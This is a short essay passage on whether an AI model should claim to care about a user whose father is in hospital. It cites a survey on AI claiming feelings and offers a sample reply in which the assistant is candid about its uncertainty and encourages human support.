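The hardest question is whether the assistant cares. Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status, and others are confident that no AI system feels anything. An assistant should therefore not tell the woman that it has been worrying about her father or that it loves talking to her. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, almost half of the participants had encountered AI that claimed to have feelings or thoughts. Of these, 51.1% said AI should not do so and 18.5% said it should.

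The assistant can instead describe what it does. It might tell her, "I can pay attention to what you write and try to help. I don't know whether I care the way a friend does, and I won't lie awake over this." If she replies that this is why she prefers talking to it, the assistant can agree that it makes some things easier to say. It can also point out that it can't sit beside her in the hospital waiting room, and ask which friend she would want there.
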